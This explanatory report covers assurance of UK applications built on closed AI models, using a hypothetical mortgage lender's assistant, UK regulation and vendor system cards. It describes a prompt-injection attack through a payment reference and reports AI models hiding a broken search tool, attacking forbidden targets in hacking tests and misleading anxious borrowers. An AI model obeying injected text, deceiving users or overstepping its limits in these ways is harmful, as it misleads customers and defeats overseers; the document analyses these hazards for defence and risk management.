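# Assuring UK applications built on AI models that the deploying organisation cannot inspect

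## Closed models, the applications built on them, and what assurance means

A closed model is an AI model whose owner keeps its weights private and lets other people use it only by sending it text and reading its replies through an online interface. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study its internal workings and alter it. OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy.

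The vendor is the company that develops a closed model and sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs a product on a model it did not develop. In Britain, a deployer might be a bank, a council, a hospital trust or a ten-person software firm. Its software uses the model through an application programming interface (API), sending text over the internet and receiving the model's reply. Deployers buy this service either directly from the vendor or from a host, a cloud company that runs the vendor's model on its own infrastructure.

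Customers deal with an application rather than directly with the model or the API. The application is the whole product, including the model, its instructions, data sources, tools, filters, user interface and the staff procedures around it. The deployer has to vouch for all of this, even though much of the application's behaviour depends on a model the deployer cannot inspect.

### The layers of an application

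*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, describes a hypothetical regulated financial advice firm. The firm's assistant runs on another company's model, answers clients and can carry out transactions. Following a single question through an assistant like this shows most of the parts of a typical application.

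A client asks about moving savings into a fund. The user interface takes the question and identifies the client. The deployer's software then attaches the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the client normally never sees. These instructions set out the assistant's role, the subjects it should decline and when it should pass the client to a human adviser. Next, in a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the firm's documents and attaches passages that look relevant, such as the fund's fee sheet. The model can use the fee sheet only because the software supplies it with the question.

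The request also includes a list of tools, such as one that looks up a balance and one that places an order. The model outputs a structured request to use a tool, and the deployer's software determines whether to carry it out. The deployer's filters may remove account numbers before any data leaves the deployer's systems, and may check the reply for forbidden content.

The bundle then goes to the host, where it passes through the vendor's safeguards before reaching the model. These safeguards often include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and replies for dangerous material.

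| Layer | The deployer sees and changes | The deployer observes only the effects | The deployer cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Wording, warnings, who may log in | What clients do with an answer | – |
| Deployer's instructions | The full text of every version | How far the model follows them | How the model processes them |
| Retrieved data | Its own documents and search rules | Errors in outside web pages or data feeds | How outside suppliers compiled them |
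| Tools | Permissions, approval steps, logs of each call | Which tool the model asks for | The workings of tools that other firms supply |
| Deployer's filters | Rules and thresholds it wrote | Mistakes by a bought-in filter | The workings of a bought-in filter |
| Host | Choice of host, account settings, records of its own requests | Delays and outages | The serving software and hardware |
| Vendor's safeguards | At most a few settings on offer | Refusals and blocked replies | Most rules, thresholds and screening models |
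| Model | Choice of model and a few settings | Outputs | Weights, training data, internal computation |

The deployer's control ends where the request leaves its own software, and beyond that point the layers are hard to tell apart. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, reviewed the public documents on OpenAI's models and concluded that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system containing a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its likely complexity, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. If a deployer's requests go through such a router, two similar questions can go to different models. Afridi and colleagues also found that less technical detail has been published about newer generations than older ones, although organisations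 use the newer ones for more.

For example, the invented advice firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five plausible causes. The firm can look for three of them in its own records: a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection (text hidden in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction), and a weakness in the checks guarding the transaction tool. The other two are a model update and poisoned data in the extra training that adapted the model. For these, the firm can replay old requests and notice that the answers have changed, but the vendor, not the firm, has the means to examine the model and find out why.

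### What assurance means

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) describes AI assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". These are three separate tasks, and much of what is called assurance covers only the first. Suppose the advice firm measures its assistant's accuracy by asking it 500 past client questions, and finds 15 wrong answers. Evaluation means deciding whether a 3% error rate is tolerable when the answers concern people's pensions, which requires a judgement about consequences that no test supplies. Communication means telling the people who will rely on the result what the firm did, what it found and where the finding stops applying.

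A model has to be assured for a particular use, because the same model may be fit for drafting internal memos but unfit for advising on pensions. Assurance is also ongoing, and BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, defines it as covering an AI system throughout its lifecycle, from design to monitoring in use.

Developers, deployers and outside specialists can all carry out assurance. Application-level assurance here means assurance of one product in one setting, based on evidence that the deployer can obtain. Legal requirements for what a deployer must show are a separate matter and vary by sector.

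How much confidence assurance deserves depends partly on how closely the assessor could look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, defines an audit's assurance level as the confidence its conclusions warrant, given its scope, access and methods.

### Grades of access

An assessor at the bottom of the scale has only documents. For a closed model, these include the system card, which is the vendor's published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The assessor can learn from them that the vendor tested for a particular hazard and what it reported, but has to take the rest on trust.

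Black-box access means being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not see its internals. An assessor with this access can put a thousand client questions to the model and count the errors. White-box access means being able to examine or alter the model's weights and internal computations. A researcher with this access can measure the activity inside the model while it answers, or train it further to see whether it already had an ability that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

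Grey-box access lies between these, but researchers define it differently. Brundage and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model, such as the raw scores it gives to possible next words or the reasoning text it produces before answering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count that reasoning text as part of black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use grey-box to mean holding an application's logs, prompts, document store and tool records without the model's weights or training data. Their standard example of a grey-box investigator is an organisation that deploys a third party's model.

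A deployer therefore has grey-box access to the application but black-box access to the model. Because a deployer's thorough knowledge of its own layers can be mistaken for knowledge of the model, the grades of access below always refer to the model.

Deployers normally have less than "black-box" access as Charnock and colleagues define it in their grading of access for outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities. Their black-box tier can include a version of the model without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, earlier versions saved during training, and the option of switching off the safety classifiers. Testers who have only the commercial product, as most deployers do, fall below that tier. At that level, safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. When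 the deployer gets a refusal, for example, it may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, had learned to decline, or produced an answer that a filter then removed. The difference does not matter for many purposes, since the client gets the same refusal in every case, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to establish what the model could do if the safeguard failed. This is one reason why researchers regard black-box access as too weak for auditing the model itself.

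Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it. Deployers have more time than outside experts. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas a deployer can test a live service for months, provided it can afford to and the vendor doesn't change the model. But deployers usually have less information. An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement may receive the vendor's full internal test reports, while an ordinary customer usually gets only what the vendor publishes.

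### The information that assurers need

The government's roadmap lists five kinds of information that an outside assurer needs about an AI system, and says that the amount needed varies by service. The list makes no special provision for closed models. The following compares it with the layers above.

| What the roadmap lists | What a deployer of a closed model can supply | What it cannot supply |
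|---|---|---|
| Requirements that fix the boundaries of the system's function and use | All of it, for the application | – |
| Inputs, such as training data, and outputs, such as answers to queries | Prompts, retrieved documents, answers, any data it used to adapt the model | The vendor's training data |
| The algorithm that generated the model, and its parameters | Nothing beyond the vendor's public description | Both |
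| Oversight and change management, including monitoring, updates and repairs after release | Its own monitoring and change records | A full record of the vendor's changes to the model and safeguards |
| Documents on management and governance | Its own policies, roles and approvals | The vendor's internal records |

Only the algorithm and parameters are missing entirely. Entries that a deployer can partly fill are more of a problem, because they make the file look complete. For example, a change log that records every edit to the model's instructions but no changes to the model itself is easy to mistake for a full history.

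Assurers told the government that they often struggle to get information from the firms they examine. The roadmap attributes this to firms worrying about commercial confidentiality or sharing too much, putting delivery first, or not appreciating the risks their systems pose. A firm that deploys a closed model may be entirely willing to co-operate and still have nothing to share, because the information belongs to the model's vendor, with which the assurer has no contract. The roadmap proposes guidelines on sharing information between firms and their assurers, but these would need to address vendors too to help in such cases. It also proposes secure computing environments, which would reach vendors by letting an assessor test a model without either side revealing confidential information. The AI Security Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI, has piloted one with Anthropic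 and the non-profit OpenMined. However, the UK government notes that the institute focuses on security risks from advanced AI and on developers' evaluations, and does not cover assurance along the whole supply chain.

Official guidance on who should disclose what information is still being prepared. In June 2026 ministers announced an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium led by BCS. Its products due in the first year include a statement of information access requirements. *One year on* (2026), the trade association techUK's notice for a September review of the roadmap, described the mapping of these requirements as work in progress. For now, deployers have to draw up their own lists of what to ask vendors for.

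### How common the position is

The best British figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published their fourth joint survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's news report on the findings, *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

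Third parties supplied 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that the firms rated as highly material, meaning those that matter most to the business or its customers, the third-party share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) adds that highly material systems fell from 16% to about 7% of the total, although their number grew. The number of highly material third-party systems therefore rose by more than half in two years, at least among the firms that answered.

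Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed in-house, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. When asked about governance, 54% named the difficulty of applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. Banks use these principles to check and document the models they depend on, but the principles were developed for models that a bank could inspect. The FCA had heard of a similar difficulty from a different group. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reported in April that the regulator had spoken to around 140 firms during 2025 and described assessing suppliers' AI against a firm's own risk framework as a "challenge".

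Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic system reviews. Deployers can close this gap in checking, because monitoring an application doesn't require access to the model's weights. The gap matters more as applications begin to take actions, and 46% of the same firms had AI agents that could do so within predefined rules.

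These figures need careful interpretation. The survey was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026), of the law firm Burges Salmon, pointed out while it was open, and firms with an organised AI programme may have been more likely to respond. "Deep knowledge" and "high materiality" are the firms' own assessments. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so their practices strongly affect any percentage based on systems. The regulators also cautioned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years, and that caution applies to the rise from 35% to 53%.

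The survey's "third-party" category is an imperfect measure of closed models because it includes older kinds of bought-in software, such as fraud-scoring models, and a bank that built its own assistant on a vendor's API may have classed it as in-house. Generative AI, which includes the large closed models, made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The nearest earlier figure is from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that foundation models made up 17% of use cases. The two categories are similar enough to suggest rapid growth but too different to measure it. The survey provides no evidence about organisations outside finance, fewer of which have a tradition of checking models at all.

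## Deciding what the deployer has to show

Since assurance is tied to one use, a deployer has to pick specific claims, such as "the assistant quotes the early repayment charge in our records", and collect evidence for each one. Which claims it picks depends on what the application does and what the law requires of the deployer. It also depends on where the possible harms come from, because a deployer cannot produce evidence about causes it cannot examine.

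A hypothetical UK mortgage lender has built a customer assistant on a closed model. The lender also takes savings deposits, so it answers to both the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Customers log in and type questions. The assistant reads their account data, including the balance, interest rate and date a fixed rate ends, and searches the lender's product documents. It also drafts forms, such as requests to switch rate or extend the term. The customer checks and submits the form, and a member of staff decides what to do with it. The assistant cannot move money or change an account. Its instructions are to pass anyone who wants a recommendation to a human adviser, because advising on mortgages is itself a regulated activity.

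The assistant handles 2 million conversations a year. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 200 times a year, and a one-in-a-million fault about twice.

### What UK rules require

As of December 2026, the UK has no general AI statute. A deployer's duties come from rules on personal data, consumer protection, security and particular industries, most of which predate generative AI.

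| Rules | Reach | Force | Evidence the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Law, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A risk assessment before launch, supplier contracts, records on accuracy, security and fairness |
| FCA conduct and accountability rules | Firms the FCA authorises | Binding on the firm and its senior managers | Data on how customers fare, records of who approved what |
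| PRA model risk principles | Banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectation | An inventory of models with risk ratings, independent validation, monitoring |
| Outsourcing and operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | Binding rules, with supervisory expectations on top | A contract with information and audit rights, an exit plan, tests of severe disruption |
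| Critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers to the financial sector | Binding on those suppliers | None |
| AI cyber security code of practice | Organisations that develop or operate AI systems | Voluntary | A security risk assessment, test results, written reasons for using poorly documented components |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, cloud and other digital services, managed service providers, data centres | Not yet law | None yet |
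| NHS clinical safety standards | Makers of health IT in England and the organisations that deploy it | Mandatory | A hazard log and a safety case, overseen by a trained clinician |

#### Personal data

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies to the lender because the assistant reads account data and customers type in details about themselves. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. Controllers must comply and be able to demonstrate that they do. Before launch, the lender will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a document describing what the lender will do with the data, what could go wrong for customers and how the lender will reduce those risks.

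A deployer may prefer to treat its vendor as a processor, which formally leaves the deployer in charge. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, observed during its 2024 consultation on generative AI that many firms describe themselves as controller and processor when joint controllership may fit the facts better. The developer of what the ICO calls a closed-access model has already decided much about how the model handles data, and the deployer can't change those decisions. Joint controllers must agree who is responsible for what. If both are responsible for damage to a customer, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the cost.

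The lender therefore has to work out who makes the decisions at each stage of the processing. For example, it chooses which account fields to send, so it needs evidence that the assistant uses no more of them than necessary. The vendor chose the training data, and the lender can only ask about it.

UK GDPR also gives people safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them with no meaningful human involvement. These include the right to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. The lender's design seems to fall outside these rules because staff decide every request. The lender needs evidence that this happens in practice, because if staff approve 300 drafted forms a day without reading them, their involvement isn't meaningful.

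#### Financial services

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor those outcomes, so the lender needs to know whether customers who used the assistant understood their options and got help when they were struggling to pay. It can't learn this from accuracy figures alone. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives are responsible for the parts of the business they run, even when the firm bought the model from someone else. The regulator can take action against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

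For banks, the most demanding document is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which covers vendors' models as well as a bank's own. A bank should satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standard, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit the bank's use, and monitor the results. A lender using a closed model can monitor the results thoroughly, but it can check the vendor's assumptions only as far as the vendor has published them, and it usually has to take the validation on trust. More than half the firms in the regulators' 2026 survey named this difficulty.

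The PRA has not written a separate version of the principles for AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the principles are technology-agnostic but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and pointed out that AI adoption was among the PRA's supervisory priorities for the year. A bank should therefore expect its supervisors to ask about AI, even though there is no AI rule for them to cite.

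Practitioners have found SS1/23 awkward to apply to generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of a group of firms and experts that advises the Bank and the FCA. Members noted that firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under the SS1/23 principles, which makes it hard to match the controls to the actual use. They proposed managing risk across the whole system, including prompts and retrieved documents, and also testing the individual parts, because a supplier can update a model separately from the rest of the system. They also wanted firms to be able to take mitigating factors into account when rating risk. The lender could then argue for a lower rating because its assistant can't move money. These are members' views rather than policy, so a bank relying on them would still have to persuade its supervisor.

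The outsourcing and resilience rules deal with dependence on a supplier. Firms have to identify their important business services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. An outage of the lender's assistant is an inconvenience if customers can telephone instead, but if the lender has cut its call-centre staff because the assistant works well, the outage might leave borrowers unable to arrange a new rate before the old one expires.

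#### Whether any AI vendor is a critical third party

Since January 2025, the Treasury has had the power to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the services concerned. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. Breeden replied that an AI provider could qualify if the failure or disruption of its services would endanger financial stability.

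According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The list therefore includes large hosts but no standalone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is also a vendor, with its Gemini models.

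Designation gives the lender only limited assurance. The regulators oversee particular systemic services, not a supplier's whole business. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that designation differs from authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of those services. Regulators may ask whether Google's cloud would survive the loss of a data centre, but the answer would not show whether a model running there misreads a table of charges. Financial firms also remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

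#### Security

The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers and to "system operators", the organisations that deploy an AI system. A deployer that builds its own application may be both. The code is voluntary, but a large customer can write it into a contract. Two of its provisions suit closed models well. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model or component should be able to justify the choice in writing, and operators should re-run evaluations on the models they intend to use instead of relying on the results supplied with those models.

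The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create binding duties, although few deployers would owe them directly. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November and that it was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Providers in scope would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what happened. Providers would also have to report significant security incidents that had not yet interrupted any service.

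A bank would benefit from these duties as a customer, though it isn't their main target. If an attacker broke into its host's systems, the bank could expect a warning, which today depends largely on its contract. A software firm that runs AI systems for other businesses might itself count as a managed service provider and have to send these warnings. Neither should plan around a start date yet because, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained, the requirements on risk management and incident notification will come through secondary legislation after consultation. Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a Lords committee has complained that the Bill lacks the security standards the country needs.

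#### A contrast from health care

England's health service handles the same problem with two linked standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the hospital or surgery that deploys it. Both organisations must appoint a suitably trained clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose. The hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's case alone, because a tool that is safe in an outpatient clinic may be dangerous on a ward where nobody has time to check the notes it writes.

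Financial rules place heavy duties on the lender but don't require its supplier to provide a safety case. Health care is only partly better off, because the manufacturer of a note-taking tool for doctors is often itself a deployer, building on a closed model from a vendor that makes no claim about clinical use. The hospital then receives a safety case written by a company that couldn't inspect the model either.

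### Sorting hazards by two questions

The hazard log is worth using outside health care. It records the cause of each hazard, the possible harm and the controls. A deployer of a closed model can also record whether the cause lies in the application or the model, and whether the deployer can observe the hazard or at least limit its effects.

Substitution helps the lender find the cause of a failure. The lender can replay a failed conversation with a different model in the same application, then put the same question and documents to the original model outside the application. A failure that appears in any application using that model, given the same material, is a model-level hazard. Some failures are caused by neither the model nor the application, such as those from an outage at the vendor or host.

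| Hazard in the lender's assistant | Where the cause lies | Can the lender observe it? | Can the lender limit the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from an out-of-date product document | Application | Yes, by comparing answers with current documents | Yes, by controlling which documents the search can reach |
| Wrong answer despite correct documents | Model | Yes, by testing and by sampling conversations | Yes, by having ordinary software supply the figures |
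| One customer sees another's data | Usually application | Yes, in access logs | Yes, by tying each session to one customer |
| Vendor or host exposes stored conversations | Vendor's or host's service | Only if the company reports it | Partly, by sending less data |
| Prompt injection | Both | Partly, because a successful attack can look like a normal reply | Yes, through narrow permissions and checks on replies |
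| Unfair treatment of a group of customers | Both | Partly, by comparing groups over many conversations | Partly, by changing instructions and offering human help |
| Recommendation that amounts to mortgage advice | Both | Yes, by sampling | Yes, through filters and handover to an adviser |
| Staff approve drafted forms without reading them | Application | Yes, by inserting test forms with known errors | Yes, through training and smaller workloads |
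| Vendor outage | Vendor's or host's service | Yes, at once | Yes, by keeping telephone staff or a second supplier |
| Silent update, meaning a change in behaviour without a publicly named version and date | Vendor's service or model | Partly, by repeating the same tests | Partly, by switching off affected functions |
| Same mistake at many firms using one model | Model | Not from one firm's data | Only for its own customers |
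| Dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers | Model | Not reliably | Only for use through this assistant |
| Misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues ends that its developer and user did not intend | Model | Not reliably | Partly, by restricting what the assistant can do |

The two questions are separate because the best remedy is often in a different layer from the cause. Suppose a customer owes £180,000 and wants to leave a fixed rate early. The charge is 3% this year, or £5,400, but the assistant quotes next year's 2%, or £3,600. If the search attached an old table of charges, the fault is in the application. If the request contained the right table and the model read the wrong row, the fault is in the model, which the lender can't repair. However, the lender can have its own software calculate the charge and insert it in the reply. The model would still tend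 to misread tables, but this would no longer affect the charge quoted.

Prompt injection also arises from both the model and the application. A stranger might send a borrower's account £1 with a payment reference telling the assistant to give out a fraudster's phone number. The model does not reliably separate instructions from data, and the application lets text written by strangers reach it. The assistant can't move money, so the attacker can't empty the account, but a false phone number in the lender's own chat window could still do serious damage. The lender can strip payment references from requests and block any phone number that isn't on its own list. Both controls work even if the model follows every injected instruction.

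Some hazards are harder to observe than others. Unfair treatment, for example, rarely shows in a single conversation. Suppose 5% of conversations are with customers who write in limited English, and the assistant misleads them in 8% of those conversations, against 2% for everyone else. The overall error rate is 2.3%, close to the rate for other customers, but the assistant misleads customers with limited English in 8,000 conversations a year. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a practice that puts people of a particular ethnic or national origin at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the organisation can justify it. The lender will find the problem only if it measures the groups separately, which may mean collecting data it would have preferred not to hold.

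A single firm can't see some hazards however carefully it measures. Members of the Bank's consortium distinguished a provider's outage, whose effects spread within minutes, from correlated errors, which build up gradually at many firms and may become apparent only when someone compares errors across firms. If one popular model slightly overstates what self-employed people can afford to borrow, each lender sees a few unremarkable mistakes, but a regulator with data from 50 lenders might see a pattern. Members suggested that supervisors should ask whether the wider financial system can observe, test and contain an AI system's behaviour, as well as whether each firm can deploy it safely.

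A clean test result is weak evidence that a model has no dangerous capabilities or will not behave in misaligned ways. A mortgage lender, for instance, has no reason to ask the questions that would reveal a skill at hacking. The lender can still reduce the consequences by limiting what its assistant does. An assistant that discusses only mortgages is of little use to a hacker. If it can draft forms but not submit them, a misbehaving model can also do less harm, although it could still mislead a customer.

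### Whether deployers should answer for hazards in the model

Suppose the lender's model tends to play down the cost of extending a loan when a customer sounds anxious. The lender's instructions don't encourage this, and its tests may well miss it. Some borrowers then take longer loans than they need and pay thousands of pounds in extra interest.

There is a good argument for making the vendor answerable, since it holds the weights and training records and employs people who understand them. It can look for the tendency once and correct it for every customer, whereas a thousand deployers would repeat the same search with worse tools. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that making it bear the cost of accidents would prevent the most harm. A small deployer also has little bargaining power. It can't make a vendor release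 test results, and a duty it can't perform will produce paperwork instead of safety. It also can't always switch vendors, since the consortium's members found limited alternatives among suppliers of models and computing power.

One argument for leaving the duty with the deployer is that the deployer chose to use the model. The vendor sells a general-purpose model and doesn't know that the lender will use it to discuss debt with anxious people. The same tendency might be harmless in a tool that tidies spreadsheets. Only the lender can judge the risk in its own setting, restrict the assistant or decide to do without it, and the lender keeps the savings from using it. If it could pass the blame to the vendor, it would have less reason to pay for a better-documented model or keep experienced staff on the telephones. Customers also need someone they can complain to. They have a contract with the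 lender and can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they have probably never heard of the vendor, which may be abroad.

Separating compensation from investigation resolves part of this disagreement. The deployer's side has the better case on compensation, because a borrower who has lost money shouldn't have to prove which layer of the software caused it. The vendor's side is right about investigation, since liability won't enable the lender to examine weights it doesn't have. Data protection law already provides a way to combine the two, by letting an injured person recover full compensation from either joint controller and leaving the companies to divide the cost between them. But a small deployer may pay first and then find that its contract prevents it from recovering the money.

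Giving vendors the job of investigation doesn't mean accepting their conclusions. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that the government "cannot rely solely on" AI developers to assess and manage the risks of their technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He was defending independent testing by the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists. His argument supports testing by a third party with deep access to the model, but it doesn't support asking a mortgage lender to do the same work.

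Current rules deal with compensation much better than with investigating the model. The lender answers to its customers and regulators for what its assistant does, whatever the cause. No UK statute makes a vendor test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour before selling access to it, but Parliament is considering powers over AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised these powers as very broad. Breeden pointed to a shared responsibility model from a joint group of authorities and financial firms. It sets a baseline for dividing responsibility for security risks between AI providers and their financial customers, but does not settle who should check whether an assistant tends to mislead anxious borrowers.

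The Consumer Duty complicates this because it concerns foreseeable harm. If the vendor discloses in its system card that the model sometimes understates costs to distressed users, the lender could have foreseen the harm and should have tested for it. The lender has a better defence if the vendor knew about the problem but published nothing. Disclosure therefore shifts some responsibility from the vendor to the deployer, and a deployer that has not read the vendor's documents will struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps.

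### The claims the lender settles on

The sorting determines what kind of claim the lender can make about each hazard. Where it can observe the hazard, it can claim a measured rate. Where it can limit the effects, it can claim that the limit holds whatever the model does. The second kind is usually sturdier, because a change to the model can make a measured rate out of date overnight but can't give the assistant permission to move money. The lender settles on five claims:

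- When a customer asks for a figure in the account records, the assistant gives a wrong one less than once in 1,000 times.
- No conversation can retrieve another customer's records.
- Whatever the model outputs, the assistant cannot move money, change an account or submit a form.
- Error rates for the customer groups that the lender has identified as at risk stay within a margin it has set in advance.
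- If the model becomes unavailable, customers can still reach staff in time to meet any deadline on their mortgage.

If 600,000 conversations a year involve a figure from the account records, an error rate of one in 1,000 means that up to 600 of them will contain a wrong figure. The senior manager responsible should know this number before approving the claim. The lender might reasonably require a much lower error rate for early repayment charges, where a mistake can cost thousands of pounds, than for the date of the next payment.

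The lender does not claim that the model is free of dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour. It keeps those hazards in its log, along with what the vendor and outside evaluators have reported about them and the limits it has placed on the assistant.

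## Reading the vendor's documents and contract

The lender depends largely on what the vendor tells it about hazards it can't observe, such as dangerous capabilities. Before signing, it can usually read a system card, a usage policy, a change log and the standard contract, and ask for the vendor's certificates, though the vendor didn't produce any of these specifically for mortgage lenders.

| Document | What a deployer can learn | What it leaves out |
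|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, known weaknesses and safeguards at launch | Performance in the deployer's application, and often the exact version tested |
| Usage policy | Forbidden uses, and conditions on sensitive ones | How reliably the model keeps to the policy |
| Certificate | Which company processes an auditor checked | How the model behaves |
| Change log | New models, retirements, prices | Many changes in behaviour under an existing name |
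| Contract | The duties the vendor accepts and the limits on what it will pay | In most standard terms, any promise that answers are correct |

### Finding the right system card

Some models share a card. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer using Terra has to read both documents and work out which of Astra's results apply to Terra.

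Anthropic does the opposite and sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the general product, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. For cybersecurity and protein design, the comparison table on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives scores only for Mythos, so a customer buying Fable shouldn't expect to match them.

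Vendors also correct their cards after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and two days later corrected a misreported test setting and charts that named the wrong product. Deployers should keep a dated copy of the version they relied on.

### One card, sorted by who can check it

Suppose the lender's assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) contains some statements the lender could retest, some that an outside evaluator backs, and some for which OpenAI is the only source.

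| Statement about Astra | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| It scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians | Any deployer, because the test is public |
| It hides a broken search tool far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Any deployer, using its own search tool |
| It causes unintended harm in 3.0% of difficult workplace tasks when told to confirm risky actions | A deployer can write similar tasks but can't repeat OpenAI's |
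| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases | Gray Swan, a security testing firm, measured this |
| It attacked forbidden targets in some simulated hacking exercises | The UK's AI Security Institute found this |
| It drew 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol on 54,218 replayed coding tasks | Only OpenAI |
| Its training data went through filters to reduce personal information | Only OpenAI |

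#### What the lender can retest

Retesting can catch errors. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. A deployer repeating the test also needs to read the scoring rules. Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional was 68.2, but OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points and its published score was 64.7. A health software firm that compared its own raw score of 68 with the published score would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

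The broken-search test is more useful to a mortgage lender. The lender can disconnect its document search, ask 200 questions about its products and count how often the assistant answers without reporting that the search failed. OpenAI ran its version without the standard instructions that discourage this kind of deception in OpenAI's products. An application built on the API won't have those instructions either, unless the deployer adds similar ones.

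OpenAI also ran many of its safety tests without the filters it uses in normal service. The results help compare models, but they don't predict how often the deployed system will refuse to answer the lender's customers.

#### What outsiders have confirmed

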